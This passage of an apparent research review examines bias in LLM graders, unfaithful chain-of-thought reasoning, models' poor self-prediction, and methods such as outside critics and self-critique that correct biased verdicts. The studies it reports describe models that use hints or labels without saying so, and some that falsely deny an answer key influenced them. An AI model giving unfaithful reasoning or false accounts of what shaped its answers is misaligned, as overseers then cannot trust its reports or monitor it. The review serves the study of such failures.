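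Some of those decisions probably changed by chance. The reported significance level implies about 350 changed decisions among 2,500 applications, roughly 220 in one direction and 130 in the other. If chance produced equal numbers in both directions, religion caused only about 90 of the changes, and a model that reported every influence would cite religion in about a quarter of the changed cases. Claude cited it in 12.4%, about half as often as it should have, which is better than the raw figure suggests.

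Models differed widely in how often they mentioned personal characteristics. On one race-related feature, GPT-4.1 mentioned race in 6% of its responses to the original applications, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 67.5%. Grok sometimes cited an applicant's background as a reason for admission, but in loan decisions it tended to note the background and dismiss it as irrelevant. The study's formal definition counts such dismissals as mentions. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) uses a stricter scheme that separates reasoning that ignores a cue, reasoning that mentions it without using it, and reasoning that uses it to reach or justify the answer.

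Arcuschin's team used GPT-5-mini to look for mentions, and it matched human labels on 84% of 100 samples. It more often found a mention where people saw none than missed one they saw, so the study may have missed some unmentioned biases.

### Placebo labels

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether uninformative labels still affected graders. Five small open models, all released in 2023 or 2024, compared pairs of summaries. In most of the tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same LLM, but one was labelled as coming from an LLM and the other as coming from an older summarisation method. Two people who checked 100 pairs judged 94 and 92 of them to be ties.

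The study compared five conditions:

- Blind: no labels.
- Truth: the labels in their nominally correct order.
- Flip: the same labels reversed.
- Placebo: credible-looking badges that say nothing about quality.
- Reveal-after: a verdict under the reversed labels, then a second verdict after the grader sees the "correct" ones.

For each labelled condition, the team compared the verdicts with the blind ones and counted any increase in the verdict the label favoured, in ties and in the opposite verdict. The anchoring score is the first increase divided by the sum of all three. For example, Gemma 2 9B with a criteria-based prompt returned 840 ties, 97 wins for summary 1 and 63 for summary 2 when it saw no labels. With placebo labels, it returned 240 ties, 540 wins for summary 1 and 220 for summary 2. Summary 1 gained 443 verdicts and summary 2 gained 157, so these counts give an anchoring score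 of 443 / 600, or 0.74.

The criteria-based prompt was meant to make the grader reason step by step through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, but placebo labels shifted verdicts more with it than with a prompt that simply asked for a verdict. With the simple prompt, the labels raised summary 1's share of verdicts by 21 to 45 percentage points for four graders. With the criteria-based prompt, the same four shifted by 44 to 67 points. Qwen2.5 7B moved towards summary 2 instead, by 23 points with the simple prompt and 67 with the criteria-based one.

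However, this is only a weak test of reasoning before judging. The paper describes the prompt as asking for notes and scores first, but the published template only lists the criteria and puts the verdict before a short explanation. Some figures in the study's breakdown also conflict with its counts. For example, it lists a 27-point move into ties for Qwen2.5 7B with the simple prompt, although that grader returned no ties.

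A third prompt, Proof-Before-Preference, largely removed the effect of the labels. The grader first wrote notes on each criterion and cited passages to support them. It then scored the summaries using only those notes, which it could no longer edit, and the scores determined the verdict. With placebo labels, neither summary's share of wins changed by more than 1 percentage point for any grader.

Proof-Before-Preference achieved this mainly by leading the grader to declare ties, which made up 82% to 93% of verdicts with placebo labels. Ties were the right answer for most of these pairs, but a grader that always declared a tie would also have appeared unbiased. The study reports near-unanimous preferences for LLM summaries over those from older methods, but it doesn't specify which prompt produced them. It is therefore unclear whether a grader using Proof-Before-Preference can still identify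 a better summary.

The cause of the shifts is also uncertain. If graders preferred the "LLM" label, reversing the labels should have made them choose the other summary. With the simple prompt, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B chose summary 1 in all 1,000 pairs under both arrangements. Gemma chose it 540 times without labels, 1,000 times with the "true" labels and 800 times with the reversed ones. The presence of labels seems to have mattered more than which summary had which label, and the study reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs that might help explain why.

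Tapwal and colleagues also examined the explanations for verdicts that labels had not changed. Using an automatic measure, they classed about 43% of Mistral's explanations as leaning towards the label, 25% to 35% of Llama 3.1 8B's, and 10% or less for each of the other three graders. A label can thus affect a grader's explanation even when it doesn't change the verdict.

Acknowledgement was harder to define for padding. When the team added redundant text to a summary, graders given the simple prompt favoured the added length in 30% to 55% of their explanations. A grader can praise such a summary for its "detail" without identifying the added text as padding. A search for the word "length" would miss that praise, but a broader search would also catch justified praise for useful information.

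### Stated reasoning and the real causes of an answer

Models also give explanations that don't match the causes of their answers in tasks other than grading. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which every example in a multiple-choice prompt listed the correct answer first. Models began to favour the first option, but usually justified it with other reasons. In later tests, models used planted hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer.

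In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), four models answered multiple-choice questions containing a sentence that attributed a wrong answer to someone such as a domain expert. The sentence made them choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Because the answer was wrong, its merits can't explain the shift. The models were asked in a separate turn to explain their choice, though not specifically whether the sentence had influenced it. Three of them attributed the choice to the sentence in 1.8% of cases or fewer, and the fourth in 6.4%.

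The reasoning a model writes before its answer can affect that answer and still leave out an important cause of it. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared social bias in five models' reasoning steps with bias in their answers. The correlation was below 0.6, so reasoning that looked fair did not guarantee a fair answer. Yet inserting unbiased reasoning into the prompt reduced bias in all five models, which suggests that the written steps influenced the answers.

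*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this more directly by inserting sentences into models' reasoning. One was an instruction to leave Einstein out of the answer because pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. Others gave extreme reasons, such as hatred of humans. The insertions changed the models' answers, but the models did not disclose this influence.

Training a model to reason at length doesn't necessarily reduce the number of biases it fails to mention. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on loan decisions and found the same number of unmentioned biases in each. Their filter, which removes proposed features that a model mentions, removed 97.0% of them for QwQ-32B and 97.2% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

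Results for newer reasoning models are more mixed. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 of them, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, with cues that revealed which answer a person would prefer. The models' answers followed the cues, but how faithfully their reasoning reflected this influence depended on where and how the cue appeared. The study also tested whether 11 of the models could understand the cues, and each identified the preference correctly more than 80% of the time. Without this check, a model's failure to mention a cue could mean that it hadn't understood it.

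When a model's reasoning doesn't mention an influence, that is stronger evidence that the model didn't use it if using it would have required written working. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compared hints that stated an answer outright with hints that required a calculation. Across eleven models, the reasoning remained a useful guide when following the hint required computation. A label such as "written in 1950" requires no computation, so graders can use it without mentioning it in their reasoning.

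### Asking about influence directly

A model may fail to mention a cue because it never noticed it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) tried to test this by asking models afterward whether they had noticed any hints, suggested answers or metadata. If a model's original reasoning didn't mention the hint but the model later reported seeing it, the study treats the omission as deliberate.

A model that acknowledges a hint when asked about it hasn't shown that the hint influenced its score. The hint was still in the conversation when the question was asked, so the model could have noticed it only then. Even if the model noticed the hint the first time, it may not have used it. A denial is also inconclusive, since it could be false.

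Asking a grader what score it would have given without the cue is more useful than asking what influenced its score, because an auditor can check the answer by running the model again without the cue. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) measures bias in individual decisions this way, as the difference between the original decision and one made without the biasing information. If a model's output varies by chance, the auditor would need to run each version several times.

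*Telling FIBS* (2026) asked models, including Kimi K3, "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" In the cases the study classed as deceptive, the model answered this question falsely, although its earlier reasoning had mentioned the answer key 98% to 100% of the time. The software normally removed that reasoning before the follow-up question, so some models may have answered falsely because they no longer had the information. These percentages cover only the deceptive cases, so they don't show how often models answer falsely.

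The experiments used multiple-choice questions, and a grader might answer differently when asked about a verdict. But they show that a model's denial is poor evidence that a cue had no effect, particularly if the developer hasn't kept the original reasoning.

### Predicting one's own bias

A developer might instead ask a grader about its biases before using it. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would behave in a certain way under different conditions, then compared the predictions with what the models did. The nine sets of behavioural tests covered areas such as demographic bias, giving in to user pressure, and lying. The twelve model configurations included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

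The average correlation between models' predictions of their own behaviour and their measured behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Showing models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. When the same prompt was about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28. Predictions that other models made about themselves matched a model's behaviour more closely, at 0.35. The models' predictions seemed to capture something about how AI systems behave, but little about how the models differed from one another.

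The results for demographic bias were similar. Models' predictions from a general description correlated at −0.11 with their measured behaviour. With the exact questions, the correlation was 0.26, whether the prompt asked about the model itself or about AI agents in general. The models differed considerably on this test, so a lack of variation doesn't explain the weak correlations.

Models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A grader that says it isn't biased may therefore be giving the answer most models would give about themselves.

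When models were shown their own record on other conditions, their predictions of their behaviour had a correlation of 0.19 with what they did. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, predicted their behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.28. This suggests that earlier audit results are a better guide for developers than the grader's opinion of those results.

Some evidence suggests that training can improve self-reports. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes work by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to weight attributes in particular ways when making choices, then asked them how heavily they had weighted each one. The models' reports correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. The weights were random, so general knowledge of people's preferences could not have helped. But the models may have learned facts about their preferences during training and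 reported those, without observing how they made each decision.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites less encouraging results for earlier models, which did only slightly better than chance at predicting which of two decision rules they would use. Blandfort and Pawar also found that training a model on its own record could improve narrow predictions but changed the behaviour it was predicting, so the trained model was partly describing how it behaved before training.

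### What silence and admission are worth

How strongly a mention of a label indicates influence depends on how much more often graders mention labels that affect their scores. On factual answers, Qwen3 mentioned the date in 57% of its justifications and ethnicity in 46%, although its net shift was 32 points for the date and only 3 for ethnicity. It therefore mentioned the label with the larger effect only about 1.2 times as often. This compares two labels, not individual verdicts, but it suggests that a mention alone reveals little about influence.

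When Claude 3 Haiku judged creative writing, its justifications never mentioned the date label, which shifted its verdicts by 71 points, or the ethnicity label, which shifted them by 4. An auditor therefore could not tell the large effect from the small one by checking which labels the justifications mentioned.

A grader's mention of the label is still useful because it shows that the grader detected the label and gives the auditor something specific to test. A statement that the label decided the verdict is stronger evidence than a passing reference, but neither shows how large the effect is or whether the grader corrected for it.

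Justifications can also expose a problem when their conclusions don't follow from their findings. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a grader with access to software tools checked a database migration and confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly. It still failed the run after seeing a false note from a supposed expert, scoring it 0.70 instead of the 0.99 it gave without the note. A reader could spot the contradiction in the justification, but would need the score given without the note to tell how much the note had changed the result.

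## What happens when an outside critic flags a verdict as biased?

A grader's own justification often leaves out what influenced its verdict, so a developer might have a separate model check for bias. This critic reads the question, the answers and the verdict. If it flags the verdict as biased, the grader receives that feedback and evaluates the answers again. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) built such a critic, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector, in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*. It works from the text alone, so developers can use it with closed models they cannot retrain.

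### Training the critic

The team needed verdicts it knew to be biased, so for each of four biases it prepared about 500 questions in two versions, one plain and one designed to mislead the grader.

| Bias | Questions | Change in the second version |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | School maths problems | The correct answer loses its working and keeps only the result |
| Position | Pairs of chatbot answers | The two answers swap places |
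| Bandwagon | Pairs of chatbot answers | An invented line says that 90% of people prefer the worse answer |
| Sentiment | Multiple-choice science questions | The correct option sounds gloomy and the wrong ones sound cheerful |

One sentiment item presented the correct length of an ice skate, 11 inches, as disappointing and the wrong options, 11 feet and 11 miles, as impressive.

A verdict counts as biased if the grader chose the correct answer in the plain version and a wrong one in the second version, and as not biased otherwise. Averaged over eight graders, this rule labelled 31.3% of verdicts as biased on the verbosity set, 15.0% on sentiment, 12.9% on position and 12.5% on bandwagon.

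The rule counts a verdict as biased only if it changes from right to wrong. When the answers swapped places, 54 of GPT-4o's 500 verdicts changed that way and 67 changed from wrong to right. The rule leaves out the 67, although order or chance decided the verdict in both groups. It suits the bandwagon set better, because the invented majority changed 74 of GPT-4o's verdicts from right to wrong and only 7 from wrong to right.

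A reasoning model, the teacher, then analysed the verdicts. Its prompt contained the second version of the question, the grader's verdict, the grader's name and the bias to look for. The teacher typically named the possible bias, compared the answers, considered whether a model of the grader's ability was likely to make this mistake, and concluded "yes" or "no". The team kept the roughly 1,670 analyses whose conclusion matched the rule's label and used them to train four open models as critics, with 1.5, 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. On a test set of about 500 verdicts, half of them biased, the 14B critic gave the right label 82.8% of the time.

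### The correction loop

In use, the procedure has four steps:

1. The grader gives a verdict.
2. The critic writes an analysis of the verdict that ends in "yes" (biased) or "no".
3. If the critic concludes "no", the verdict stands.
4. If the critic concludes "yes", the grader reads the analysis and decides again. The critic can then check the new verdict, up to a fixed number of rounds.

The critic isn't given the plain version of the question, so it has to infer the bias from the answers. The team counts a verdict as biased only if it is also wrong, so when there are two answers, a correct flag implies that the other one is better. Detecting the bias therefore comes close to solving the problem. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 had chosen a long answer saying that a man's son was born 8 years ago. The critic worked out that the man was 37 and had become a father at 23, so the correct answer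 was 14. Given this critique, DeepSeek-V3 switched to the other answer, which just said "14".

Each analysis is about 470 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and takes 1.5 seconds on a single high-end graphics processor. At the paper's estimate of $0.00238 per analysis, checking a million verdicts would cost about $2,400.

### Results for eight graders

The table shows results with the 8B critic, as percentages. The first three columns give accuracy on the misleading versions, before and after the critic's help. The last column gives consistency, which here means the share of pairs on which the grader was right in both orders.

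| Grader | Verbosity | Bandwagon | Sentiment | Position (consistency) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.6 → 91.2 | 51.8 → 58.8 | 82.4 → 85.2 | 54.4 → 61.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.8 → 85.4 | 50.2 → 63.4 | 70.5 → 83.3 | 59.2 → 63.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.0 → 96.4 | 55.8 → 67.0 | 81.4 → 87.2 | 52.4 → 59.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22.6 → 87.0 | 59.6 → 68.8 | 69.5 → 83.0 | 59.8 → 63.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.2 → 93.4 | 54.2 → 62.2 | 78.4 → 82.6 | 54.2 → 62.6 |
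| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2 → 92.0 | 34.6 → 54.0 | 64.4 → 86.6 | 34.6 → 43.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2 → 94.0 | 65.6 → 71.0 | 86.1 → 90.0 | 53.4 → 61.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61.9 → 93.7 | 66.3 → 71.9 | 87.4 → 89.9 | 55.8 → 66.4 |

Every figure in the table rose. But these graders all date from 2024, and newer ones may have less bias to correct. Xu and colleagues, for instance, found no bias towards padded answers in the frontier models they tested.

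The paper's headline result is an average accuracy gain of 18.5 percentage points, the mean of the gains for verbosity (37.2), bandwagon (9.9) and sentiment (8.5). The paper leaves out position on the grounds that the critic is meant to keep verdicts the same when the answers are swapped, rather than make the grader better at recognising the correct one. For position, consistency rose by 7.2 points, but accuracy across the two orders rose by less than 1 point. Including position would lower the average gain to about 14 points. The mean gain for bandwagon and sentiment alone is 9.2 points.

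Further rounds of criticism can help a little more. When Yang and colleagues allowed up to five rounds, the average score across the four biases rose from 75.7% to 79.6% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 73.9% to 77.2% for GPT-4o-mini. The starting figures match the averages in the table, so the main results appear to come from a single round.

### What the verbosity test measures

Most of the headline gain comes from a test with an extreme difference in answer length. The correct answers averaged 103 tokens in the plain version and 2 in the second version, while the wrong ones averaged 139 in both. The wrong answers in the second version were therefore about 70 times as long as the correct ones, a far larger difference than in the 2026 *Judging the Judges*. For example, one problem asks how many children are following an ice cream truck, and the grader had to choose between "25" and several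 lines of faulty working that ended in 5.

Shortening the correct answer to "25" also removed the working that supported it. A grader that can't solve the problem has no way to check the number alone, so it may choose the answer that shows working even if it has no general preference for long answers. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects both length bias and the loss of useful information.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that the critic did more than remove a bias. This grader was right on 47.4% of pairs with both answers at full length and 20.2% after the cut. Removing its length bias should have brought it back to roughly 47%, but with the critic it reached 92.0%. On 240 of the 500 pairs, it was wrong with both answers at full length but right with the critic. Most likely, the critic solved these problems and the grader adopted the result. The stronger graders' accuracy with the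 critic was much closer to their accuracy on full-length answers. GPT-4o scored 92.0% with both answers at full length, 71.6% after the cut and 91.2% with the critic. These scores are consistent with the critic removing the bias, but a critic that simply supplied the answers could also produce them.

Similarly, on the bandwagon set, 5.8 of the 9.9 points gained came from pairs that the graders had judged wrongly even without the invented majority. Because the majority always favoured the worse answer, any push away from it made the verdict more accurate. In ordinary use, the popular answer is often the better one, so the same push could overcorrect.

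The smallest critic's results are further evidence that the verbosity set is unusually easy to improve on. With this 1.5-billion-parameter critic, accuracy rose by 26.3 points on verbosity, did not change on bandwagon, and fell by 0.3 points on sentiment.

The team also built a fairer test of verbosity bias from factual questions, keeping the correct answer the same and expanding the wrong one from a few words to a paragraph. One question asked what a bridge is for, and the grader had to choose between crossing a gap and a detailed account of how bridges generate electricity from traffic. The 8B critic raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy from 71.2% to 79.6%, a gain of 8.4 points, compared with a gain of 64.4 points on the maths problems. The 14B critic raised it to 88.2%. Both critics had seen verbosity bias only in maths during training, so some of what they learned carried over to another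 subject.

### Comparison with a bias warning

Warning the grader about bias is a much simpler alternative to using a critic. Yang and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 70B with a prompt that told it to focus on correctness and ignore length. Accuracy on the verbosity set rose from 56.2% to 57.6%, compared with 94.0% with the critic. Similar warnings raised consistency on the position set from 53.4% to 55.8% and accuracy on the bandwagon set from 65.6% to 66.4%, but lowered accuracy on the sentiment set from 86.1% to 85.6%.

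On average the critic beat the warning by 12.8 points, or by 4.9 points when verbosity is excluded. But the warning prompt for the maths problems also told the grader to name its choice and write nothing else, while the critic had hundreds of tokens to work out the answer. The comparison doesn't show how much of the critic's advantage comes from spotting bias and how much from extra reasoning. A grader that solved each problem before choosing might have closed much of the gap, since doing so greatly reduced GPT-4's grading failures in Zheng and colleagues' maths test.

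### Smaller gains on other benchmarks

The critic helped less on JudgeBench and LLMBar, two tests whose questions came from outside the team's own data. LLMBar checks whether graders can recognise the answer that follows an instruction. The table gives the average accuracy of the eight graders, in percent.

| Test | No critic | 8B critic | 14B critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, verbosity | 68.1 | 69.1 | 79.2 |
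| JudgeBench, verbosity | 70.5 | 72.6 | 77.3 |
| LLMBar, bandwagon | 69.4 | 71.4 | 76.5 |
| JudgeBench, bandwagon | 57.8 | 59.5 | 62.4 |

The 8B critic, which produced the 18.5-point headline figure, raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 points on these benchmarks. Accuracy fell in 7 of the 32 combinations of grader and test, and Llama 3.1 405B dropped from 80.7% to 74.1% on the JudgeBench verbosity items. The 14B critic raised accuracy by an average of 5 to 11 points, with a fall in only one combination. The paper's text quotes the 14B averages when it summarizes these benchmarks, so those averages and the 18.5-point headline figure come from different critics.

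This pattern makes sense if the critic helps partly by working out the answer. An 8B model can solve most school maths problems but is less likely to solve hard ones that a grader fifty times its size has got wrong. Its mistaken flags can then lead the grader to change a correct verdict.

### Why the explanation matters more than the flag

To find out what made graders revise their verdicts, researchers gave GPT-4o either the critic's full analysis or only the conclusion that a verdict was biased.

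| Bias | No critic | Label only | Full analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 71.6% | 76.4% | 91.2% |
| Position (consistency) | 54.4% | 56.6% | 61.0% |
| Bandwagon | 51.8% | 53.6% | 59.0% |
| Sentiment | 82.4% | 83.2% | 85.2% |

The label alone produced between a quarter and a third of the full gain. There were only two answers, so a grader that fully trusted the label could have switched to the other one. Evidently, GPT-4o often kept its first choice when it had no reasons to change it.

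The analysis may have worked because it explained the bias or because it contained the solution. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, since an analysis of a maths verdict usually does both. A better test would use a critique that describes the bias without solving the problem.

A critic can sometimes lead the grader to the right verdict even when its own solution is wrong. In one example, a question asks how many minutes a sleepwalker spent in bed, and the correct answer is 452. The grader had chosen a long wrong answer that an invented majority supported. The critic made arithmetic mistakes, arrived at 498 and declared both answers wrong. It still concluded that the majority had swayed the grader, which then switched to 452. The new verdict was right, but a faulty analysis could also lead a grader to abandon a correct one.

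### Graders that keep a flagged verdict

Yang and colleagues measured the share of flagged verdicts that a grader leaves unchanged, which they call stubbornness, and the share of those unchanged verdicts that are wrong, which they call overconfidence. For example, if the critic flags 100 verdicts and the grader keeps 30, of which 20 are wrong, its stubbornness is 30% and its overconfidence is 67%.

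Stubbornness can be justified, because the critic sometimes raises false alarms that a good grader should reject. Larger models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were more stubborn, and closed models were generally more stubborn than open ones. Two smaller closed models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were the most overconfident.

The paper suggests that these smaller models inherited the confident style of their larger versions without the same ability to reason. That is speculative, since the experiment recorded only whether verdicts changed and whether they were right. Overconfidence also depends on the critic. If a weak grader makes more mistakes than a strong one, more of the flags against it will be correct, and more of the verdicts it keeps will be wrong, even if it is no more reluctant to change its verdicts.

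### Has the critic learned to detect bias or just to distrust long answers?

In the verbosity data, the shorter answer is always correct, and in the bandwagon data, the majority is always wrong. A critic could do well on both by flagging every verdict for the longer or more popular answer, without examining the content. On other data, it would overcorrect whenever that answer was better.

To check for this shortcut, the team built two diagnostic sets that reversed the pattern. The longer answer is always correct in the set made from the maths problems, and the majority is always right in the set made from the chatbot answers. A critic that has learned the shortcut will wrongly flag good verdicts in both.

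One version of the critic learned only from the "yes" and "no" labels, and another learned to write the full analysis. The label-only critic was highly accurate on the original test set but misclassified most of the diagnostic examples, and its accuracy on the verbosity set fell to zero. The critic trained on reasoning stayed accurate on both the original test set and the diagnostic examples. Writing out a comparison of the answers seems to have made it rely on their content, at least for maths problems and chatbot answers similar to those in its training data.

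The diagnostic sets test whether the critic's flags are correct, not whether the grader's final verdicts are. They also reverse two biases that the critic had already seen in training, and the critic transferred poorly to new biases in a 2026 test.

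## Can a grader correct itself once it is told which bias to look for?

Yang and colleagues' critic needs training data and a second model. It is simpler to have the grader check itself, either by guarding against a named bias while it grades or by reviewing its verdict afterwards. Earlier research on self-correction gives reasons to doubt that this works.

### The dispute over self-correction

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models revise their answers without outside information about whether they were right. GPT-4 answered 200 school maths problems, reviewed each answer for mistakes, and answered again. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. The team concluded that models cannot reliably judge whether their own reasoning is correct, so they change some right answers to wrong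 ones as well as fixing wrong ones.

Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction, which Huang and colleagues traced to flaws in the experiments. Some had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which kept it from changing right answers to wrong ones. Another had copies of a ChatGPT model debate each other's answers, but compared the result with a majority vote over fewer responses. When both methods used nine responses, the debate was 83.0% accurate and the vote 88.2%. In one writing task, the revision prompt contained instructions that the original prompt lacked. With a better original prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt and 75.1% after correcting itself.

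Self-correction can also make a model more biased towards its own work. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had models revise their output for ten rounds and keep a revision only if they scored it higher than the version before. A human rater then marked 50 translations from Yoruba on a 25-point scale. GPT-4 overrated its first translations by 8.06 points on average and its final ones by 14.6, although the translations had not measurably improved. The selection rule may partly explain the increase, because the model is more likely to keep a revision that it overrates.

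Newer results suggest that whether self-correction helps depends on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. One task was to find values that make a logical formula true, which is hard to solve but easy to check. Self-correction raised Haiku's accuracy on this task from 75.6% to 93.6% without making any correct answers wrong. On multiple-choice reasoning problems, it fixed 12.75% of all answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong. This suggests that a grader is more likely to correct a wrong verdict on a maths answer than on an essay.

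Telling a model where to look might help. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) concludes that models can correct reasoning errors they cannot find, provided they are given the error's location. The hint probably has to be accurate. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors without hints but only 15.5% when it first tried to locate them itself. A developer with an audit can give the model better information than its own guess, at least about the kind of error to expect.

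### A test of warnings and self-critique

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* that bias differs from faulty reasoning. They say a grader already has the knowledge to judge fairly but doesn't use it by default, so naming the bias may be enough to correct it. They tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 and two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B.

The experiment covered seven biases, with 500 items for each. Four of the test sets came from Yang and colleagues. For the other three, Llama 3.3 70B rewrote both answers in each pair:

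- Authority: the wrong answer gained invented citations and academic jargon.
- Confidence: the wrong answer claimed certainty, while the right one sounded unsure.
- Formatting: the wrong maths solution gained headings and typeset equations, while the right one was in plain text.

In one authority item, the wrong answer cited a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." as showing that phones die if charged past 100%. The right answer said only that nothing in particular happens.

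The experiment compared four conditions. The standard prompt told the grader to choose the correct answer, avoid any bias and give no explanation. The bias warning named one bias and described how it could mislead the grader. In self-critique, the grader gave a verdict under the standard prompt, analysed that verdict step by step for the named bias, and then decided again. In the last condition, Yang's 8B critic wrote the analysis instead of the grader.

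The table shows accuracy in percent, except for position. For position, it shows the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places, whether or not those verdicts were correct.

| Grader | Method | Verbosity | Position | Bandwagon | Sentiment | Authority | Confidence | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 94.0 | 87.4 | 95.4 | 86.4 | 78.8 | 99.0 | 97.6 |
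| | Warning | 95.2 | 85.6 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 99.0 | 96.8 |
| | Self-critique | 98.6 | 91.8 | 97.4 | 89.8 | 84.4 | 99.4 | 98.4 |
| | Outside critic | 97.8 | 82.0 | 96.4 | 87.6 | 81.2 | 99.0 | 95.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Standard | 95.0 | 80.0 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 71.2 | 92.4 | 95.2 |
| | Warning | 94.4 | 83.9 | 89.0 | 86.0 | 82.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| | Self-critique | 95.8 | 78.2 | 92.8 | 89.4 | 82.4 | 96.2 | 97.2 |
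| | Outside critic | 97.2 | 76.2 | 91.4 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 91.4 | 94.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Standard | 76.4 | 83.7 | 90.2 | 78.9 | 51.0 | 92.8 | 91.2 |
| | Warning | 75.4 | 86.4 | 95.8 | 81.2 | 74.8 | 96.4 | 90.8 |
| | Self-critique | 91.6 | 87.8 | 96.2 | 82.5 | 65.6 | 96.2 | 95.6 |
| | Outside critic | 89.4 | 60.4 | 92.6 | 82.3 | 61.8 | 91.6 | 88.6 |

Self-critique improved all 21 combinations of grader and bias except gpt-oss-120b on position, and the average gain across all 21 was 4.6 points. Warnings improved 13 combinations, left one unchanged and lowered seven, for an average gain of 3.4 points. Most of that gain came from the authority set, where Gemma rose from 51.0% to 74.8%. Without that set, the average gain was 1.3 points from warnings and 3.6 from self-critique.

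The smallest differences mean little, because results can vary by almost a point between runs. The paper gives both 91.8% and 92.6% for Claude's consistency after the same kind of self-critique. Of the seven losses with a warning, only Claude's fall on position, from 87.4% to 85.6%, was larger than one point. Claude had been warned to reconsider if it was leaning towards the first answer by default, which may have pushed it too far towards the second. The paper doesn't report which position Claude favoured afterwards, so this is a guess.

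### Claude's errors on invented citations

Claude judged 394 of the 500 authority pairs correctly under the standard prompt and got 106 wrong. The warning fixed 62 of those errors (58.5%), while self-critique fixed 28 (26.4%).

The warning must also have spoiled about three correct verdicts. Claude started with 394 correct, so fixing 62 errors should have brought the total to 456, but an accuracy of 90.6% means it got 453 of 500 right. Self-critique fixed 28 errors and spoiled no correct verdicts, since 394 plus 28 is 422, which matches the reported 84.4% exactly. However, it left 78 errors in place.

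Yin and colleagues found that the critic often recognised the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still concluded that the verdict was unbiased. One question was what link Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism had confirmed. The right answer said, with some uncertainty, that there was no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Claude had chosen the other answer, which said that Wakefield had documented a link. In its critique, Claude noted that the journal had retracted the paper and that the research was fraudulent. But it kept the wrong answer, having decided that the verdict probably rested on relevance because that answer addressed the question more directly.

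The critic's instructions help explain this. The critic was told to judge whether the verdict showed bias, not whether it was right, and to answer "no" in ambiguous cases. A critic can rarely rule out a reason other than bias for choosing an answer, so it may leave a verdict alone even when it can identify the answer as false. The warning avoided this problem by directing the grader to ignore citations and judge the facts. A critique that first checked the chosen answer's facts might fix more errors, but the study didn't test one.

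### Whose verdict it is, and whether the bias has a name

The grader was criticising its own verdict, so it might have been inclined to defend that verdict. Yin and colleagues checked this by telling Claude that the verdict was either its own or a different model's. The results differed by at most 0.8 points on any bias. However, Claude saw only which answer the grader had chosen, not the grader's reasoning. A grader that can see its own reasoning might defend its verdict more strongly.

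A second control tested whether the critic needs to be told the bias in advance. Claude received one version of the prompt about "any systematic bias" and another that defined all seven biases without identifying which one applied.

| Bias | Standard | Bias named | All seven defined | No bias named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 94.0 | 98.6 | 97.8 | 94.8 |
| Position | 87.4 | 92.6 | 90.2 | 93.2 |
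| Bandwagon | 95.4 | 97.4 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| Sentiment | 86.4 | 89.8 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| Authority | 78.8 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 80.8 |
| Confidence | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Formatting | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.4 | 97.4 |

A general critique gained 1.8 points on average, compared with 3.1 when the prompt named the bias, although the paper concludes that the general critique works nearly as well. Naming the bias made little difference for position and sentiment but mattered for verbosity, where the general critique recovered only 0.8 of the 4.6 points. For authority, the list of seven definitions did as well as naming the bias, which could help a developer who doesn't know which bias to expect.

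### Could extra reasoning explain the gains?

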